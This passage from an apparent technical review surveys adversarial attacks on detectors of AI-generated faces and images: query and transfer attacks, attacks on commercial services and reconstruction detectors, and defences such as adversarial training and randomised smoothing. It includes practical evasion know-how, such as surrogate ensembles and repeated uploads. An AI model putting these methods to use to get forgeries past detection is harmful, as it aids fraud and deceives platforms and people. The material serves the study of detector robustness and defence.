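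This is far fewer queries than NES needed, even though the attacker learns less from each one. The comparison is rough because the detectors and query budgets differed. One possible reason for the gap is that a real photograph provides a useful direction, which NES has to find from noise. When Chen and colleagues placed JPEG compression in front of the detector and let the attack adapt to it, the attack succeeded every time and needed only slightly more queries. The attack also worked on a commercial detector.

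Label-only attacks do not always work so well. Chen and colleagues also tested an earlier method, HopSkipJumpAttack, starting from a real photograph, and it succeeded on 18% to 100% of the fakes. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) reports that its system withstood the same method, though that system has a different task, checking whether an image came from one particular generator.

### Query attacks on diffusion faces

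The most recent comparison uses faces from a diffusion model. Du, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *TIGA*, gave four existing query attacks 1,000 queries each and a budget of 16 grey levels. The four target detectors had learned from images made by the same diffusion model and were more than 95% accurate. The table gives average success rates across the four detectors, and the share of attacked images labelled real after very light JPEG compression (quality 95):

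| Attack | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| Square Attack | 99.9% | 82.1% |
| BruSLe | 97.1% | 84.6% |
| R²BA | 99.6% | 77.8% |
| TIGA | 100% | 98.5% |

An attack can therefore succeed on nearly every original file and still lose a fifth of its successes when someone saves the images again. But heavier compression does not always help the detector. At quality 10, one detector labelled 86% of the SimBA images real, compared with 2% at quality 95, probably because the compression itself caused the errors.

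TIGA, the new attack, adjusts a diffusion model's intermediate results at each of the 50 steps that turn noise into a face. At each step it tests ten directions with two queries each, for a total of 1,000 queries. It chooses those directions partly from the gradients of three surrogate detectors, so it combines a query attack with a transfer attack. Its success rate fell to 93.5% without the surrogates and to 82.8% without the queries. The attack can change hair colour or skin tone because it only has to produce a plausible face, not preserve an existing picture.

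Fooling one detector can make an image easier for another to detect. A detector called Effort, which none of the attacks had targeted, labelled 22% of the faces real before any attack. That figure fell to about 1% or less after Square Attack, but rose to between 54% and 60% after BruSLe. Running a second, different detector would therefore stop some query attacks, but not all of them.

### What a platform can limit

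Several groups doubt that query attacks are practical. Serrano and colleagues considered the necessary querying often infeasible, and *ARMOR++* (2026) focuses on transfer partly because query attacks take hundreds to thousands of queries. At 985 queries per frame, a ten-second video at 30 frames per second would take almost 300,000 queries, and the platform would have to return a score for every frame. A single profile picture, however, would take only about 1,000 queries.

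A platform could also look for the attack itself, since the attacker submits many nearly identical images. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), a paper on face recognition, notes that when each query depends on earlier answers, the queries often form a pattern that the provider can detect and block. It also cites an attack that needs only 100 queries, all chosen in advance, which could be harder to recognise.

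Chen and colleagues' results weaken the case for relying on these limits. Hiding the scores did not stop their attack, and a query limit would have to be very low to prevent 12 or even 100 queries, especially if the attacker could spread them over several accounts.

### Uploading a different face

A forger who will accept any convincing portrait can skip the perturbation and upload new faces until one passes, as Carlini and Farid pointed out. If the detector catches a share d of the fakes and each upload is an independent try, the average number of uploads is 1 ÷ (1 − d):

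| Fakes that the detector catches | Average uploads until one passes | Uploads for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 14 |
| 90% | 10 | 29 |
| 99% | 100 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

This requires no technical skill, and the forger only needs to know whether the site accepted the picture. Simple editing can make it faster. Carlini and Farid noted that resizing, cropping or recompressing an image often lowers the detection rate by more than ten percentage points. A drop from 90% to 80% would cut the average number of uploads needed from ten to five.

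Repeatedly uploading new faces loses its advantage over the NES attack when the detector is very good. In the tests by Lou and colleagues, the Wang detector caught 93.2% of GAN faces and its successor by Gragnaniello and colleagues caught 99.5%, so getting one face through would take an average of about 15 and 200 uploads, respectively. At 99.9%, it would take about as many attempts as the NES attack needed for one frame. These estimates assume that the detector's misses are spread randomly. If it recognises every face from a particular generator, uploading more of them will never work, and the forger has to change generators or alter the images.

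Repeated uploading also doesn't help someone who needs a particular picture, such as a face swap of a known politician in a specific scene. The forger could make several versions, but they would share the same footage and method, so a detector that caught one would be more likely to catch the rest.

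## Are newer detector designs harder to fool?

An attacker with full access can fool newer detectors about as easily as those from 2020. An attacker without access faces one new obstacle, which is that perturbations computed on an ordinary convolutional network mostly fail against detectors built on CLIP, a large model that links pictures to text, and vice versa. Computing the perturbations on several different surrogate models at once overcomes much of this obstacle. Almost all of the evidence comes from images made by diffusion models, so it applies to GAN faces only by analogy.

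### CLIP, small patches and reconstruction

Detectors like Wang's learn the traces of the generators in their training data, and often do badly on images from others. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, looked for more general evidence. CLIP's image network, trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, turns any picture into a list of numbers that describes it, and their detector classifies those numbers. It needed only a few example images, none from the generator under test, to perform among the best on a wide range of generators. The numbers also seemed largely independent of the faint traces that older detectors use.

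A common version, UnivFD, keeps CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a single layer on top. Anyone can download CLIP, so an attacker who knows the design has the whole model except that layer.

The detector of Cavia and colleagues scores patches of 9×9 pixels and combines the scores, so it can use local texture but not the shape of a face.

Reconstruction-based detectors run the image through a generative model and measure how much it changes. Some of them need no training at all.

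### Seven detectors under direct attack

The largest test of the first two designs is *RAID*, which Eddoubi and colleagues revised and extended in 2026. Its images come from four text-to-image models. Three of its seven detectors use CLIP, three are convolutional (including the retrained Wang network), and one is the patch-based detector.

With full access and a budget of 16 grey levels, PGD reduced the AUC to 0.00 for five detectors and to at most 0.05 for the other two. At 8 levels, every detector's AUC was at most 0.03.

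*Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues, 2024) compared four CLIP-based detectors with four convolutional ones, using attacks on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 diffusion images. Three attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image succeeded every time on all eight detectors, and a single reusable perturbation succeeded more than 70% of the time.

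The closest evidence on faces is consistent with this. Mamede and colleagues tested 60 detectors, half of them transformers, the type of network that CLIP-based detectors generally use, but none used CLIP. The lowest white-box success rate against any of the 60 was 90%.

### Perturbations that stay within one family

*RAID* reports that attacks without access to the detector removed a much smaller share of its AUC. At 16 grey levels, perturbations computed on the Wang network reduced UnivFD's AUC by only 7.3%, and perturbations computed on UnivFD reduced the Wang network's by 5.5%.

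Eddoubi and colleagues also give results for every pair of detectors at 8 levels. This table averages them by design, with the range in brackets:

| Surrogate | Loss for CLIP-based targets | Loss for convolutional targets | Loss for the patch-based target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 89% (73–96%) | 10% (2–33%) | 25% (23–28%) |
| Convolutional | 10% (−2–33%) | 57% (3–99%) | 44% (28–55%) |
| Patch-based | 9% (3–22%) | 3% (2–5%) | – |

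The CLIP-based detectors are highly vulnerable to one another, probably because they all start from CLIP.

The patch-based detector is a poor surrogate, but attacks made on convolutional networks considerably reduce its performance, perhaps because both rely on fine texture. It was also weaker before any attack, with an AUC of about 0.80. Attacks from the most damaging single surrogate lowered this to 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

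One detector, which uses a newer network called ConvNeXt, accounts for most of the wide range among convolutional detectors. Perturbations computed on the two older networks reduced its AUC by 87% and 57%, while perturbations computed on it reduced theirs by only 6% and 3%. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) reports the same imbalance. An attack computed on Corvi, an older convolutional detector, reduced the AUC of a ConvNeXt detector from 0.86 to 0.01, but an attack computed on the ConvNeXt detector reduced Corvi's only from 0.85 to 0.76.

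Other recent work has also found that attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) describes a network trained to hide fakes from one detector and then tested on another. When attacks were transferred between D³ and the CLIP-based RINE, the target detector still caught 17% of the fakes in one direction and 48% in the other.

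### Why CLIP-based detectors react to different changes

De Rosa and colleagues attribute the gap between convolutional and CLIP-based detectors to the scale of image detail each type uses. They averaged the frequency spectra of the perturbations that fooled each detector. Perturbations against convolutional networks consisted mainly of medium and high frequencies, while those against CLIP-based detectors consisted mainly of medium and low frequencies. A high-frequency perturbation, which alters fine detail, therefore changes little that a CLIP-based detector uses.

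To test how much detectors rely on fine detail, researchers filtered the highest frequencies out of unattacked images. One CLIP-based detector worked best with a filter bandwidth of 0.2, so it did not need the finer detail that the filter removed. A comparable convolutional detector needed a bandwidth of 0.3 to perform equally well.

CLIP-based detectors were harder than convolutional ones to fool into accepting a fake. Perturbations computed on CLIP-based detectors could make convolutional ones accept fakes as real. Perturbations computed on convolutional detectors mainly made CLIP-based ones reject real photographs, and only when the attack was strong enough that the distortion was no longer negligible.

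De Rosa and colleagues report similar results for ProGAN images, the closest match to GAN faces in this comparison. Attacks transferred between the two detector families succeeded less than 46% of the time at the weaker of two attack strengths and less than 64% at the stronger.

It is less clear whether CLIP's architecture or its pretraining causes the separation. Mamede and colleagues found that shared pretraining helped attacks transfer more than belonging to the same broad family did, which suggests that pretraining matters more. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Backbone is All You Need*, where they attacked detectors built on three pretrained transformers. Perturbations transferred between the CLIP and Swin detectors about 56% of the time, but perturbations from either one fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time. Perturbations computed on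 DINOv2 fooled the other two 31% and 28% of the time.

Attacks can also transfer between CLIP-based and convolutional detectors. In Mavali and colleagues' study, an attack on a CLIP-based detector reduced the AUC of a ConvNeXt detector from 0.86 to 0.16. The two detectors share a training method, DRCT, which may have given them similar weaknesses. But *RAID* tested the same two designs at the same budget and found a loss of only 28%. The two studies used different images, and neither explains why their results differ.

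### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can compute one perturbation against several surrogate detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the gradients of six detectors at each PGD step and tested the result on a seventh, leaving each detector out in turn. At 16 grey levels, the left-out detector lost between 54.7% and 97.6% of its AUC.

Suppose someone attacking the toy detector from earlier has three surrogates whose weights are all the same size but whose signs are unrelated. For each input, the attacker follows the majority sign. The majority agrees with any given surrogate 75% of the time, so the step has half its full effect on each of them. Now suppose the target's signs match the first surrogate's for 60% of the inputs and are unrelated to the others'. At 8 grey levels, an attack on the first surrogate alone lowers the target's logit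 by 9.4, which is more than the 4 needed, while an attack on either of the others has no effect. An attack on all three lowers it by 4.7, which is half as much but still enough, and the attacker no longer has to guess which surrogate to use.

The *RAID* figures follow this pattern. At 8 levels, attacks using a single surrogate reduced the target's AUC by 31% on average, and attacks using six together reduced it by 71%. But for each of the seven targets, the most effective single surrogate reduced AUC more than the six together did, by 88% on average. For the Wang network, the Corvi detector alone reduced AUC by 99%, compared with 54% for all six.

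The Common Weakness Attack, a method designed for groups of surrogates, made up much of that difference. It raised the average loss from 71% to 86% at 8 levels and from 82% to 90% at 16, but had almost no advantage at 32.

Each of the seven detectors had a relative among the surrogates, with the possible exception of the patch-based one. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore also tested the finished images, computed on all seven, against five detectors that other groups had trained:

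| Detector | AUC before | AUC after, 16 grey levels | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |

Saving the images as PNG files made almost no difference. Effort's performance dropped the least, but it was mediocre before the attack and ended up not far above chance. DDA, the best of the five detectors before the attack, fell well below chance.

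Some loss would occur without any attack, since random noise with the same maximum change reduced detectors' AUC by 9.8% to 15.9%. If noise affects Effort similarly, ordinary image damage could account for much of its 20% loss, but not for the losses of DDA and OmniAID. A budget of 16 grey levels also favours the attacker, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not call such changes imperceptible.

### Unknown targets and processed images

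Mavali and colleagues ran a similar test on four detectors: UnivFD, Corvi, and the CLIP and ConvNeXt detectors that share a training method. *RAID* uses the same four designs, and the two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent. The images came from Stable Diffusion, GPT-4o, and Chameleon, a collection of generated images that people had mistaken for photographs. The budget was 8 grey levels.

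They also processed the attacked images in two ways. The milder one, which resembles what social media sites do, shrank them to 75% of their size and applied JPEG compression at quality 50. The harsher one combined blur, shrinking to half size, JPEG compression at quality 20, and noise. The table shows the average AUC:

| Attack | No processing | Mild processing | Harsh processing |
|---|---|---|---|
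| None | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| PGD on one surrogate | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| PGD on three surrogates | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Three surrogates, with random resizing | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| One reusable perturbation | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Queries to the target | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The paper's main table gives lower figures for some attacks. The figures here are averages of the paper's results for the three collections, and they agree with its text.

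Random resizing during the attack, which works much like expectation over transformation, made the biggest difference on processed images. With this attack, the detectors' AUC was still only 0.09 after mild processing. After harsh processing, their AUC was 0.44 on attacked images but only 0.67 on unattacked ones, so they were not much use with or without the attack.

The query attack did poorly, probably because it was limited to 500 queries. Each gradient estimate used 50, so the attack could take only about ten steps. Hussain and colleagues had needed about 1,000 queries per frame.

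The averages combine very different results from different image collections. On the Stable Diffusion images, Corvi's AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.85 under the attack on three surrogates. On Chameleon, the same attack lowered it from 0.63 to 0.19. Transferred attacks seem to do more harm on images that the detector already classifies poorly. However, random resizing lowered Corvi's AUC to 0.14 even on the Stable Diffusion images.

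Eddoubi and colleagues did not design their perturbations to survive processing, but they measured what happened to them. These are the losses of AUC at 16 grey levels for each detector when it was the one left out:

| Detector left out | No processing | JPEG, quality 75 | Shrunk to 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen (CLIP) | 97.6% | 55.3% | 4.4% |
| Koutlis (CLIP) | 94.3% | 67.2% | 52.5% |
| UnivFD (CLIP) | 86.5% | 45.2% | 13.0% |
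| Corvi (convolutional) | 87.0% | 83.2% | 60.9% |
| Chen (ConvNeXt) | 78.2% | 73.9% | 34.2% |
| Wang (convolutional) | 73.5% | 72.8% | 27.4% |
| Cavia (patch-based) | 54.7% | 55.6% | 3.2% |

Compression helped the CLIP-based detectors much more than the others, which may be because compression itself harms the convolutional detectors. The losses are relative to the AUC on clean, unprocessed images, so they include any harm that processing does on its own. Mavali and colleagues found that processing alone hurt convolutional detectors more than CLIP-based ones, particularly when it was harsh. The CLIP-based detectors' reliance on broad waves seems a weaker explanation, because perturbations against them should then also be broad and survive compression better.

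### Commercial detectors

Eddoubi and colleagues submitted 50 photographs, 50 diffusion images and attacked versions of those 50 diffusion images to two commercial services, Sightengine and HIVE. Both services labelled every photograph correctly. Sightengine caught 33 of the unaltered fakes and none of the attacked ones, while HIVE caught 30 and 22 respectively. The researchers describe these results as preliminary because the sample was small.

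In tests by Mavali and colleagues, HIVE did far better on unaltered images, with an AUC of 1.00 on Stable Diffusion images and 0.98 on Chameleon. Attacks limited to 8 grey levels lowered these to 0.74 and 0.79. On Chameleon, the attack mainly made HIVE label photographs as fake. This test used only 200 images, but HIVE confirmed the results when the researchers disclosed them.

The *RAID* images are crops of 256×256 pixels, which may partly explain why both services missed so many unaltered fakes. The fall from 30 to 22 is modest, and neither test measures how these services would respond to GAN faces.

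### Detectors that measure reconstruction

Many diffusion models use an autoencoder to work on a compressed version of the image. The encoder compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers, and the decoder turns such numbers back into a picture. Every image from the model comes out of that decoder, so the same autoencoder can usually rebuild it accurately, while a photograph tends to change more when rebuilt.

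The detector AEROBLADE measures this change directly:

error(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

Here E is the encoder, D is the decoder and d measures how different two images look. A low error suggests a fake. Two later detectors correct for images that are easy to rebuild because they contain little detail. HFI subtracts the error for a blurred copy of the image, and RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy.

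Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) point out in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that the usual distinction between white-box and black-box attacks does not hold for training-free, reconstruction-based detectors. These detectors have no trained classifier to keep secret. They rely on an autoencoder, which a forger who used an open model already has.

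Two attacks were tested, both meant to make a fake as hard to reconstruct as a photograph. One changes the image to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value. The other directly increases the visible difference between the image and its reconstruction. Both are forms of projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps.

The tests used 100 photographs and 300 fakes from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and only the fakes were attacked. The AUC of all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or lower at a perturbation budget of 3 or 4 grey levels, though RDD withstood slightly larger changes than the others. The second attack was stronger, but its changes were easier to see.

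A detector can rebuild an image with several autoencoders and use the lowest error. Suppose three autoencoders rebuild a fake with errors of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.09, and the detector flags anything below 0.08. If an attacker raises only the first error, to 0.12, the detector still flags the fake because the lowest error is now 0.07. The perturbation must also raise the second error to at least 0.08. In the experiments, perturbations made to fool a single autoencoder usually raised the other errors enough to remain effective against detectors that used all three.

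Light JPEG compression helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression also made unattacked fakes harder to detect, which cancelled the benefit. Unexpectedly, one part of RDD became better at spotting fakes as the perturbation grew. This part measures how well a diffusion model can restore the compressed image, and it apparently improved because the perturbation moved the image away from anything the model would produce. The improvement weakened the first attack considerably but the second only a little.

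Other detectors train a classifier on the reconstruction error. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked two of these, DIRE and LaRE², along with AEROBLADE. With full access to the detector, and changing each pixel by at most 8 grey levels, their attacks cut the accuracy of all three to nearly 0% on images from four generators. The error that these detectors measure is small, so a slight perturbation can change it by a large proportion. For DIRE, the attack typically changed the error by about 90%.

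When the surrogate used a different detection method from the target and could also have been trained on images from a different generator, the target's average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%. Jiang and colleagues describe this as strong transfer, but it does not mean that half the fakes fooled the detector. They attacked equal numbers of photographs and fakes, and the targets put nearly every image in one class. A detector scores 50% on such a set whether it labels every image real and misses all the fakes, or labels every image fake and catches them all, with too many false alarms to be useful. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to work out how often a forger would succeed.

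These detectors may also be poorly suited to GAN faces. StyleGAN does not use a diffusion model's autoencoder, so there is no particular reason to expect such an autoencoder to rebuild a StyleGAN portrait more accurately than a photograph.

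## Which defences lower the success rate, and do they hold against attackers who know of them?

Several defences sharply reduce the success rate of attacks not designed to evade them. Few have been tested against attackers who know about the defence and design around it, and most defences that seemed to protect object classifiers failed such tests. Adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked images, has the best record. It cut the average success rate on face-swap detectors from 86% to 1%, but only for perturbations computed on the original, undefended detectors.

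### What an adaptive attack tests

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made such attacks on nine defences of image classifiers. All nine came from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and their developers had argued that the defences resisted white-box attacks. Seven of the defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker. The adaptive attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly.

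A defence can spoil the gradient by including a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or by altering each image at random so that the gradient changes between runs. It can also pass the image through so many stages that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

If a defence includes a step with no usable gradient, the attacker can run the defence normally but substitute a simpler function for that step when calculating the gradient. If the step only cleans the image and barely changes it, the attacker can leave it out of the calculation. If the defence alters images at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many alterations, a method called expectation over transformation. One group protected a classifier by altering images before classification, for instance with JPEG compression or by deleting random pixels and filling them in. The strongest versions had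 kept over 60% accuracy under attack, but gradient substitution and averaging reduced it to 0%.

Any of three test results suggests that a defence is only spoiling the gradient: a single-step attack beats a repeated one, an attacker without the model beats one who has it, or an attack with no size limit sometimes fails.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but these tests were often poor. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and got past every one using known techniques. Some of the original tests had run the attack for too few steps, and others had given it the wrong goal. For example, one defence used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images. Its developers' attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, although an attacker needs to fool only the one for the class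 the classifier outputs. Correcting this lowered the share of attacked images that the defence handled correctly from 30% to 11%.

A fixed collection of attacked images cannot replace an adaptive test, because its perturbations were made before the defence. Eddoubi and colleagues accept this limit for *RAID*, treating a poor result on its images as evidence that a detector is not robust, but a good result as inconclusive.

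### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss after an attacker has done the most damage possible:

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

Here θ is the detector's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation. PGD finds an approximate maximum for each image, and the training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked version. Because the best attack changes with the weights, the program has to repeat the attack throughout training. Seven-step PGD therefore adds seven gradient computations to each weight update.

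Adversarial training was the main defence that Athalye and colleagues could not break. They found that it did not rely on obfuscated gradients, but it gave only partial protection. Mądry's network still misclassified over half of the images when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

Adversarial training also has to use a strong attack. Another of the nine defences combined adversarial training with a coarse encoding of pixel values, and its developers reported 80% accuracy at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had been trained only against a weak attack.

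### Results on face-swap detectors

Serrano and colleagues retrained their five detectors of face swaps and re-enactments from scratch, on sets in which 20% of the images carried perturbations. Some sets used one attack and others used all three (PGD, FGSM and FPBA). The perturbations came either from the detector's own design or from several designs. The table gives the average success rate of the three attacks on the retrained detectors, according to whether the test perturbation came from the same design as the target or a different one:

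| Attacked images in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, different design | Celeb-DF-V2, same design | Celeb-DF-V2, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM, own design | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA, own design | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
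| All three, own design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, several designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The retraining barely harmed performance on unattacked images. The AUC on FaceForensics++ was 0.954 before retraining and between 0.943 and 0.955 after, and the AUC on Celeb-DF-V2 rose slightly.

Serrano and colleagues computed all the test perturbations on the original detectors, before retraining, so the 1.1% they describe as a white-box result is not one in the usual sense. An attacker with full access would use the gradient of the retrained detector, but the study did not test this attack. The low figures therefore apply to an attacker who has an undefended detector of the same design and does not know about the retraining.

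Results for the separate attacks suggest that the detectors learned to recognise particular perturbations. This table averages the five detectors, with test perturbations from the same design:

| Attack used in training | Success of PGD | Success of FGSM | Success of FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

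Training on PGD nearly eliminated PGD's success, but FGSM, usually the weaker attack, still succeeded almost a third of the time. Both attacks had the same budget of 9 grey levels, so a detector that could withstand any change within that budget, as the formula for adversarial training requires, would have resisted both. A likely reason is that Serrano and colleagues, according to their description of the method, prepared the attacked images in advance instead of repeating the attack as the weights changed. The detector could then learn what those particular perturbations looked like.

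Detectors trained on two of the attacks were also vulnerable to the third. It succeeded on 30% to 36% of images when the perturbation came from the same design, and on 39% to 40% when it came from a different one.

On Celeb-DF-V2, the success rate stayed between about 48% and 66% and was often higher than before retraining. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors overfitted to the perturbations in their training set. Some of the increase could also come from a change in ordinary errors, which these rates include and the paper does not report separately.

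### A more robust version of CLIP

Developers can also start from a network that has already had adversarial training. Mavali and colleagues tried this with UnivFD, the detector that adds one trained layer to CLIP. They replaced CLIP with RobustCLIP, a version trained further to give nearly the same description of an image with and without a perturbation. They then trained only the final layer, on ordinary images.

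They tested two versions of RobustCLIP, one trained against changes of 2 grey levels and the other against changes of 4. The attacks allowed 8 levels, and the images came mainly from diffusion models and GPT-4o. The table gives the AUC:

| Attack | Ordinary CLIP | RobustCLIP, 2 levels | RobustCLIP, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Several surrogates | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
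| Several surrogates, with random resizing | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| One reusable perturbation | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Queries to the target | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The paper's text gives somewhat higher figures for the attack with random resizing, 0.69 and 0.76.

The improvement is large, but the defended detectors would still miss most attacked fakes at a low false-alarm rate. When 5% of real photographs were wrongly flagged as fake, the version trained at 4 levels caught 54% of fakes before the attack with random resizing and 30% after it. Ordinary CLIP caught 66% before the attack and none after it.

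Mavali and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They reused the attacks from their other tests and do not describe one designed for the defended detectors. An attacker with those detectors' weights would probably do better, especially if allowed to make changes at least twice as large as those used to train RobustCLIP.

*Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) presents FORGE, a detector of AI-generated video, and tests it against a white-box attack. The title refers to adversarial training, but that term can also cover methods that do not use attacked images. The attack, PGD, lowered FORGE's F1 score, which combines missed fakes and false alarms, to 0.50, compared with 0.25 for a CLIP-based detector. FORGE was harder to fool, but 0.50 is still poor, since labelling every video fake would score 0.67 on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake videos. The attack changed the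 network's internal description of the video instead of its pixels, so its budget cannot be compared with those of attacks on images.

### Penalising steep gradients

Gandhi and Jain tested two defences on their detectors of GAN-made face swaps. The simpler one, Lipschitz regularisation, trains the detector to have small gradients, so that a small change to the image should have little effect on the score. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

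new loss = J + (λ ÷ CN) × Σ ‖∇Zᵢ(x)‖₂²

J is the usual loss, Zᵢ is one of the detector's C outputs, ∇Zᵢ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and N is the number of pixel values. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gandhi and Jain trained ResNet at four strengths and measured the share of attacked fakes that it still caught:

| λ | FGSM, black-box | FGSM, white-box | Carlini-Wagner, black-box | Carlini-Wagner, white-box |
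|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20.8% | 7.5% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 42.2% | 26.5% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 17.8% | 12.7% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 53.2% | 9.0% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 5,000 | 12.8% | 1.9% | 16.7% | 2.2% |

The white-box columns are a reasonable test of this defence, since the attacker uses the gradient of the regularised detector itself. The Carlini-Wagner attack still fooled the detector on nearly every fake. The defence did better against black-box attacks, but the most effective setting, λ = 500, also raised the share of photographs labelled fake from 8.9% to 15.6%.

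More regularisation did not consistently help. Each row describes one trained network, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and picking the best λ after seeing the results would exaggerate the benefit. Gandhi and Jain concluded that the improvement was too small for practical use.

The toy detector shows one limitation of the penalty. Halving its weights and its constant halves the gradient but also lowers the fake's logit from 4 to 2, so the attacker still needs to change each input by only 0.68 grey levels. The penalty makes the detector more robust only if the gradient shrinks faster than the logit. The ordinary part of the loss encourages this by rewarding confident scores, but that goal conflicts with keeping the gradient small.

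### Restoring the image before classifying it

The other defence tries to remove the perturbation with Deep Image Prior, a method for repairing damaged pictures. It starts with an untrained image-generating network and trains it to reproduce a single picture, the one under examination:

minimise over θ: average squared difference between f(θ, z) and the attacked image

A convolutional network trained to reproduce an attacked image from a fixed random input tends to learn natural-looking shapes before noise. If training stops at the right moment, the network's output shows the face without most of the perturbation, and the detector classifies that output instead. Gandhi and Jain stopped after 6,000 steps. The restored faces were slightly blurry, so they first gave the ResNet detector extra training in which about 40% of the images were blurred.

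They tested the defence on 100 images: 80 attacked fakes, half of which had fooled the detector, plus ten unattacked fakes and ten photographs. With the threshold they favoured, the defence caught 38 of the 40 fakes that had fooled the detector, which is the 95% figure in their abstract.

The test gives much weaker evidence about photographs. The defence labelled one of the ten photographs fake at that threshold and three of ten at the ordinary one. Nine correct labels out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. This uncertainty matters because a defence that labelled every picture fake would catch all the attacked ones, and restoration may push pictures in general towards "fake". In the examples that Gandhi and Jain plotted, the attacked fakes scored as fake for thousands of steps before the perturbation reappeared.

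The method is also slow. The full run of 10,000 steps took almost 30 minutes per image on the graphics processor used in the experiment, so stopping at 6,000 steps would take about 18 minutes. Newer hardware would shorten this, but a large website would still have to train a separate network for every upload.

Gandhi and Jain did not test an attack aimed at the restoration step, and similar defences of object classifiers have done badly against such attacks. PixelDefend uses a generative model to alter an image so that the model assigns it a higher probability. Its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9% by ignoring the restoration when they calculated the gradient. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. It kept 35% accuracy under an attack like the one its developers used, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced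 this to 15% by averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step.

Deep Image Prior would make such an attack slow, since checking each new version of the image takes many minutes. Athalye and colleagues do not count this delay as robustness, because a determined attacker can wait. An attacker might also avoid adding the noise that restoration removes. The StyleGAN search by Li and colleagues generates a slightly different face without adding a perturbation, so restoration may have nothing to remove.

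### A guarantee from random noise

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size, including those not yet invented. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each copy, and returns the most common label.

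Suppose that the noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the detector labels a share p of the noisy copies fake. If p is more than half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the final label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a bell curve below it. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the guaranteed radius is 0.58.

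The proof uses the detector that is easiest to fool among all those that label a share p of the copies fake, which is a linear detector whose gradient lies along the perturbation. Moving the image by a distance d lowers this detector's share of "fake" labels from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d ÷ σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. With the numbers above, a distance of 0.3 lowers the share from 99% to 87%, and a distance of 0.58 lowers it to 50%, where the majority changes. Any other detector with the same p keeps at least as large a share of "fake" labels at each distance.

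For a 224×224 image, a radius of 0.58 covers some of the attacks in earlier sections but not others:

| Change to the image | ℓ2 size | Within the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that got nearly every fake past the Wang detector | 0.1 | Yes |
| One grey level in 11% of the pixels | 0.50 | Yes |
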